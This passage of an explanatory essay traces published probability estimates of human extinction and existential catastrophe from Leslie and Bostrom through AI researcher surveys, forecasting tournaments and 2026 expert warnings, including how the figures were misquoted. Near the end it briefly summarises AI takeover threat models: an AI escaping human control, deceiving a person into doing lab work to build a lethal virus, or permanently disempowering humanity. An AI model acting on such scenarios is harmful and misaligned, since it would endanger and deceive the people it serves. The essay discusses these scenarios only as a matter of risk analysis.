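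Bostrom's work was not independent of Leslie's. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom called Leslie's book "excellent" and cited it for several facts, including the size of the world's plutonium stock. He thanked Leslie for comments, along with Hanson and Olum, who had both written about the doomsday argument. He also cited Joy's Wired article, which had quoted Leslie's 30 percent, and thanked Joy for discussions. Joy dated his own anxiety about technology to the day in 1998 when he met Kurzweil.

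Bostrom did not simply copy Leslie's number. Leslie's 30 percent includes 25 points added for the doomsday argument, which Bostrom refused to apply. Without those points, Leslie's estimate is 5 percent, far below Bostrom's 25 percent or more, although Bostrom's wider definition of disaster may explain much of the gap. The closeness of 25 and 30 is therefore not evidence that Leslie and Bostrom weighed the same dangers and reached the same answer.

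Rees's estimate is less closely linked to the earlier ones. He gave a chapter to the doomsday argument, which Leslie had done more than anyone to publicise, and he discussed Joy, whose best-known article contains Leslie's figure. So Rees very probably knew of the 30 percent. But he based his argument for even odds on the growing power of individuals, not on Leslie's number or Bostrom's, and he had lectured on these dangers for years before he wrote the book. Leslie's figure may have made a large number seem more reasonable to him, but nothing in his stated reasons suggests it.

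Aird warned that the estimates in his database were "unlikely to be very independent", since many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures. A standard formula shows the cost. If n estimates of the same quantity are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, averaging them is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

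Three estimates with a correlation of one half provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent estimates. Nobody knows the correlation between the early estimates, and they are not estimates of the same quantity, so their agreement is probably even weaker evidence than that.

Bostrom suspected that pessimists write more books, which would bias the published estimates even if every author worked independently. Suppose that 80 of 100 scholars put the risk at 2 percent and the other 20 put it at 30 percent. Four of the 20 write books, but only one of the 80 does, because the rest see little to write about. The average estimate is 7.6 percent among all the scholars but 24.4 percent among the five who wrote books. Someone who read all five books would overestimate the average opinion by a factor of about three.

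### How Rees's event changed

Rees's fifty-fifty odds became odds on human extinction almost as soon as his book went on sale. Tickell's review accurately quoted Rees's sentence about "our present civilisation", but the book details printed below the review give the subtitle as "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". The blurb for a later British edition, subtitled *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, gives "our species" only a 50/50 chance, and the description of the American edition gives "humanity" the same odds. American publishers had also shortened the century in the title to an hour. Rees joked in the New Statesman that they did so because "Americans seek instant gratification".

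Bostrom's two surveys show the same change. In 2006 he quoted Rees's sentence about civilisation word for word. In 2009 he described Rees as "even more pessimistic" than Leslie, and gave Rees's odds as the odds that "we shall survive the twenty-first century". Most readers would take "we" to mean the species, because the comparison comes straight after Leslie's probability of "humanity failing to survive", though it could just about mean our civilisation.

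Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute corrects the mistake in a reading list on its *Existential Risk* website, which includes works up to 2013. It points out that Rees's "oft-cited claim" was about present civilisation, which could fail without extinction or an existential catastrophe. Other writers had never made this mistake. Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, a report on a conference that Bostrom opened, says that Rees gave "our civilization" a 50 percent chance of surviving to 2100. It omits only the words "no better than", which turns his lower bound on the risk into a best guess.

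The correction did not end the confusion. Fifteen years after the book appeared, Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future* introduced Rees as someone who had given humanity "only a marginal chance" of survival. This changed both the event and the number, since "marginal" normally means much less than even. At about the same time, Rees told the Sunday Times that we would be lucky to escape "at least some catastrophic setbacks", such as social disruptions, which are much milder than the end of civilisation, let alone of the species.

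The confusion can affect calculations as well as descriptions. Aird listed Rees's odds under "total risk (or similar)", worded the event correctly and warned that most estimates within each category were not of exactly the same thing. But he also printed an average of 18.2 percent per century, the simple mean of eight converted figures. Most of these are for extinction or existential catastrophe, but one is Rees's 51 percent. Without Rees, the mean falls to 13.5 percent. The mean also uses exactly 30 percent over five centuries for Leslie's figure, although Aird recorded it as "at or above 30%".

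### How Bostrom's horizon changed

Bostrom gave no time frame for his 25 percent figure in 2002. In his 2009 chapter, he wrote in the third person that his earlier paper had been about existential disaster "in this century". This is good evidence of what he had come to mean by the figure, and perhaps of what he had meant all along. Wikipedia's article instead described the figure as an estimate of risk "over the long term".

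If the risk is at least 25 percent this century and stays the same in each later century, it comes to at least 76 percent over five centuries. If the 25 percent covers the whole of the future, the risk this century could be 1 percent or less.

Other writers changed the event that Bostrom's figure referred to, though they did not add a date. Effective Altruism Concepts' *The likelihood of extinction*, an introductory page for people deciding how to do good, correctly notes that Bostrom gave no date and that Rees was writing about a collapse of civilisation. But it presents Bostrom's figure as the odds that "humans will go extinct", when the figure also covered permanent tyrannies, stagnant societies and disappointing posthuman worlds. Someone who thought those outcomes made up half of a 25 percent risk would put extinction at 12.5 percent and still agree with his bound. Bostrom had encouraged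 this reading in 2006, when he gave his 25 percent without naming the event and then, in the next paragraph, discussed what would follow if "the probability of extinction" were lower.

### How Leslie's 5 percent disappeared

The two surveys also treat Leslie differently. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that the risk "exceeds 30%" and did not mention the doomsday argument. "Exceeds" is a little too strong, since Leslie's book put the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as" 70 percent, but it does show that 30 percent was the hopeful end of the range. In 2009 Bostrom explained that the estimate was "partly based on" the doomsday argument, but gave the risk as 30 percent without indicating that this was the hopeful end.

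"Partly" is also an understatement. Leslie started at 5 percent, so five-sixths of his final figure came from the doomsday argument. A reader who rejects that argument should go back to 5 percent, or about 1 percent per century, but neither survey gives the starting figure.

A reader who accepts the doomsday argument can make the opposite mistake of taking 30 percent to be a judgement about wars, diseases and machines alone, and applying the argument to it again. Using Leslie's implied factor of 8.1 a second time raises the risk from 30 to 78 percent. Joy's note on the doomsday argument in Wired encouraged this double counting.

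The lost details matter little for some purposes. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if its probability was very low, because all future lives depend on it. That argument works about as well with a probability of 5 percent as with 30. The details matter more to someone deciding which danger to work on first. Most of Leslie's 30 percent came from an argument that isn't about any particular danger, so only the 5 percent reflects his judgement of the dangers themselves.

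## How later estimates compare, 2006 to 2026

Leslie, Bostrom and Rees published their totals without saying how much of the risk came from each danger. After 2003 other people began to estimate each danger separately, and by 2026 many new estimates covered only artificial intelligence.

The first prominent estimate of this period was still a total. It came from the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change. Nicholas Stern and his team thought people's welfare should count equally whenever they were born, but that humanity might die out before future people could exist. They therefore discounted future welfare by 0.1 percent a year, which they treated as the yearly chance of extinction. At a constant rate, this comes to 9.5 percent over a century, somewhat above the 6.9 percent that Leslie's 30 percent implies.

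Stern's team remarked that a risk of 0.1 percent a year seemed high, because a species that had always faced it would be very unlikely to have survived until now. The chance of lasting 200,000 years at that rate is effectively zero. A constant rate suited a calculation about climate policy, but the team did not derive it from estimates of particular dangers.

### A number for each cause

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute polled attendees of its conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published the results, which give the median estimate of the chance of each kind of disaster before 2100.

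| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
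| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes together | | | 19% |

Artificial intelligence made up about a quarter of the 19 percent, the same share as nanotechnology weapons. AI was also unusual because the median estimate of the chance that it would kill a billion people was the same as the median for it killing everyone. For war, the two figures were 30 and 4 percent. The typical participant seems to have thought that some people would survive a war that killed a billion, but that an AI that killed that many would kill everyone.

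The poll was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes are likely to be more worried about them than most people. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* still judged the institute's results more reasonable than those of some later attempts, but too old to use as current estimates.

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the subject. He gave no new figure of his own. The range is below his earlier bound of 25 percent, if that bound also covered a single century.

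The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known breakdown in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, a concept close to Bostrom's existential disaster, over the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
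| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for about 60 percent of Ord's total. He started from a roughly even chance that machines would outperform humans at almost every task within the century, which he took to be the view of experts. His estimate of 1 in 10 for AI therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such machines are built. A reader who is certain they will be built within the century, but otherwise agrees with Ord, would double his figure for AI.

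In 1996, Bracewell wanted Leslie to give a breakdown like this, and Beard, Rowe and Fox recommended doing so the year Ord's book came out. If the dangers are independent, Ord's separate estimates combine to about 18 percent, close to his rounded total, or about 9 percent without AI. But each estimate is still one person's judgement, and Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective.

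### What AI researchers have answered

Ord is a philosopher, and some readers wanted to know what the people building AI thought. Since 2016, a research project led by Katja Grace has surveyed scientists who publish at leading AI conferences. The wording of its questions has changed over time.

| Answers given in | What respondents judged | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | |
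| 2022 | The same | 5% | |
| 2023 | AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | The same as in 2023 | 10% | 18.3% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the figure for 2016, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the next one. Both rounds mentioned extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so the 5 percent can't be divided between extinction and milder outcomes. The later wording is narrower but still includes futures in which humans survive and have permanently lost control of their affairs, so the event is closer to Bostrom's existential disaster than to Leslie's extinction. The main question has no time limit and covers only risk from AI, so its answers can't be compared directly with the Oxford total or Ord's.

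The project collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and about one person in ten replied. The organisers thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the sample came from.

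The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion shifted much less. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 percent. If about two dozen of them had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have fallen below 10. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

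Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the headlines that followed the 2023 round, in which researchers appeared to give AI a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity. The Effective Altruism Forum post cited the very different answers produced by small changes in wording as evidence that respondents had not thought carefully. In 2023 the median date was 2047 for machines to match humans at every task but 2116 for full automation of human labour, although the two dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 answers.

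Grace's project, AI Impacts, replied to its critics in its *FAQ*. Everyone who finished the survey had answered questions about outcomes similar to extinction, asked in two ways. In 2023 there were four versions of these questions, and the median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. This is a good answer to the criticism that the result depends on one odd phrase. It does not show that respondents had worked out a probability, because people who thought a disaster was unlikely but possible might also write 5 percent each time.

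An inconsistency in the 2022 answers supports that suspicion. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 percent when the cause was human failure to control AI, but 5 percent when the cause was AI for any reason. The first can't be more likely than the second, because a failure of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Different people answered the two questions, and medians near the boundary between 5 and 10 percent are unstable, so the respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But a difference between 5 and 10 percent in these surveys deserves little weight.

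Other surveys suggest that many researchers worry more about other problems. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* described a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Portfolio, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. That is compatible with a median estimate of 10 percent, because someone can think there is a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe at some unknown date and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading.

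Who is asked can matter far more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the researchers' 2023 answers with those of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean. The question was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried to begin with.

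*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10 percent to the survey question. Their answers varied much less than those of human experts, but they are hardly independent, because developers train such models on overlapping collections of text that probably include the earlier surveys and much commentary on them.

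### A tournament that ended in disagreement

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a tournament they ran from June to October 2022 to give people a reason to improve their answers, which a poll does not do. The participants were 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

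The organisers could not pay people for being right about extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Bostrom had made the same point when he wrote that only a fool would bet on it. The organisers instead used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. This gives everyone a reason to take the other side's arguments seriously, and the organisers can pay out at once. But it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which could all be wrong.

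They also distinguished extinction from lesser catastrophes. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The totals in the next table come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the experts' figures for AI come only from the tournament's AI specialists.

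| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Both groups thought a catastrophe much more likely than extinction, but they differed about how often one would lead to the other. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of about three in ten for the experts and one in nine for the superforecasters. They disagreed most about AI, where the specialists' probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

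Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains why people had expected the experts and superforecasters to converge. The experts knew the subjects and the superforecasters knew how to forecast, so each group should have learned from the other through discussion. Karger and colleagues found that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. They suggested this is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by events soon.

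The same organisers then studied a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. A collapse counted only if the world's population stayed below a million, or its economy stayed tiny, for a million years. The participants looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

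The two groups differed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Because these estimates cover more than extinction, they do not show that the sceptics expected extinction later. But they suggest that the groups disagreed partly about how quickly AI would become powerful enough to cause great harm, and evidence on that question has since accumulated.

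### Whether accurate forecasters know more about extinction

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-range questions were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. This removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower figures, the belief that their general skill made them more accurate even in fields they knew less well.

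The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated progress the most. If the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction depended on slow progress in AI, they now have reason to raise them. But they could still be right that advanced AI would be unlikely to kill everyone, even though they underestimated how soon it would pass these tests.

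The extinction forecasts remain almost untested. In 2022 the AI specialists gave extinction from AI a 0.02 percent chance by 2030, and the superforecasters gave it 0.0001 percent. Because both groups thought extinction by then was very unlikely, humanity's survival to 2030 would be almost no evidence about who was right. It would favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.0002.

Short-range accuracy is therefore useful mainly for checking the steps leading to an estimate. As noted in the Effective Altruism Forum post, nobody has good data on whether skill at forecasting the next year or two carries over to the distant future. Weather and election forecasters often find out how accurate they were, but the tournament's participants had to judge an event that has never happened, and most of them used arguments about technology that did not yet exist.

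### Forecasts and warnings in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The event being forecast was again the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years.

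| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of the risk from all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

These are the median expert's figures, and they show how much an overall estimate depends on expectations about the technology. Someone who thought the two futures equally likely, and ignored everything between them, would put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent. Someone who agreed with that person about the dangers of any given machine, but gave the rapid future an 80 percent chance, would put it at 8.4 percent.

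The figures are probabilities of a disaster that could fall well short of extinction. One that just met the definition would kill about 830 million people and leave more than seven billion alive. If a quarter of such disasters ended in extinction, as the AI specialists' medians implied in 2022, the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 would be about 2.5 percent in the rapid future and 0.5 percent in the slow one. These results are only a rough guide, because the ratio and the figures came from different people.

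Panel members also disagreed about which risks to count under AI. Some argued that AI was becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated dangers such as nuclear war as large risks in their own right. Ord's table has the same problem. If an AI system helped a terrorist design a virus, the resulting plague could be counted under AI or under engineered pandemics. Moving all of Ord's engineered pandemics to AI would raise AI's share of the total risk from 60 to 80 percent but leave the total unchanged.

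Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can't be used as probabilities of extinction, because "catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody changed course. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, in which more than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century.

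Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that its work could kill everyone. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?" (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, but the summary above it changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which moves the end of the period from 2036 to about 2030.

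Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, compared with five centuries for Leslie's. A constant risk of 10 percent per decade would amount to 65 percent over a century, though Hubinger did not suggest that the rate would stay constant. Other figures from the same weeks are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50 percent, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70 percent within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down.

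SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the interviews in which Irving gave his figure. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, and called that absurdly high. Palisade Research, the organisation behind the interviews, acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. The interviewees are well informed, but their opinions don't show what a typical employee thinks.

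Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The remarks are consistent if he meant only that he had no grounds for rejecting 10 percent, but then he would also have had trouble rejecting 1 percent.

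Critics made two kinds of objection. One came from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who argued in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that these estimates were not. She is largely right about Hubinger's number. Compare it with the view of a sceptic who gave extinction almost no chance. If humanity survives the decade, the evidence will favour the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.1. Williams's figure is easier to test, because if humanity survived three years without regulation or a slowdown, the evidence would favour the sceptic by a factor of more than three.

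Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, criticized a scenario in which an AI system kills everyone with a virus. He argued that making a working organism requires the right order, temperature and surroundings as well as the right parts, so an attempt would probably fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a much cleverer system could trick a human into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it might use an automated laboratory instead.

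Those replies address how the machine could make a virus but not how the virus would reach every isolated community, a gap also present in Leslie's account of disease. Xing's objection is also limited, because it concerns the difficulty of only one method, and Hinton thought there were "countless other ways". If a system far more capable than any human tried to kill everyone, showing that one plan is hard would be only modestly reassuring. But nobody can check a probability that rests on undescribed methods.

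A more systematic way to avoid relying on scenarios is to use reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. It is hard to decide which class AI belongs to. It could be classed with new technologies, new species or invading armies, which have caused extinction at very different rates. Freitas Groff (2023) tried different ways of choosing and combining such classes and obtained probabilities of extinction from AI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, so the choice of class changes the answer more than a thousandfold. Most classes did not support a probability above 50%, which counts against Soares's view that extinction is the most likely outcome, but the top of the range is still far too high to dismiss.

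Freitas Groff found much higher probabilities, between 5 and 60 percent, that AI would control the resources humans control now. The difference matters for every survey that combines extinction with disempowerment. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the risk of the two combined by 2100, and their median estimate was 25 percent. One respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent and attributed most of the risk to permanent disempowerment, which the respondent thought might not be bad.

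### Whether the total rose

The next table sets out the main estimates since 2003. Only rows with the same event can show whether opinion changed.

| Estimate | Who and how | Event and horizon | Total risk | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review, 2006 | Assumption by economists | Extinction, 0.1% a year | 9.5% per century | Not given |
| Oxford poll, 2008 | Informal poll at a conference | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | 5% |
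| Bostrom, 2013 | His summary of other people's views | Existential disaster this century | 10 to 20% | Not given |
| Ord, 2020 | One person's judgement, by cause | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Forecasts after four months of debate | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3%, from AI specialists |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% |
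| AI researchers, 2024 | Survey by email | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no horizon | Not asked | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Forecast that assumes rapid AI progress | Death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 15% | 10% |

The estimated probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 19 percent at Oxford to 6 percent among the tournament's experts. The estimate for AI fell less, from 5 to 3 percent, so its share of the total grew from about a quarter to about half. AI became the largest danger in these figures mostly because people gave lower probabilities to the other dangers. The two groups had different participants, and not everyone in the tournament was a conference-goer with an interest in catastrophe, so the fall may reflect who took part more than any change of mind.

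Changing views of nanotechnology explain some of the shift. Bostrom ranked its deliberate misuse first in 2002, and the Oxford participants gave nanotechnology weapons and accidents about as much probability as AI. Ord did not list it separately. Over the same years, he and others came to regard AI as the technology most likely to escape human control, whereas Joy had feared this of robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

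Ord's estimate of 17 percent for existential catastrophe, a wider category than extinction, is within the range that Bostrom had called typical seven years earlier. Estimates of the total risk seem to have stayed about the same while the share attributed to AI grew.

AI researchers became somewhat more worried between 2023 and 2024, but experts' estimates were no higher on the 2026 panel than in the 2022 tournament, which used almost the same definition of catastrophe. The tournament's experts put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent, and the panel's experts put it at 15 percent even when they assumed rapid progress. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12 and 10 percent. In the four years between the two, AI progressed faster than experts expected, and public warnings became much more alarming. Either the panel's experts started out less worried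 than the tournament's, or they did not take the faster progress as evidence that AI was more dangerous.
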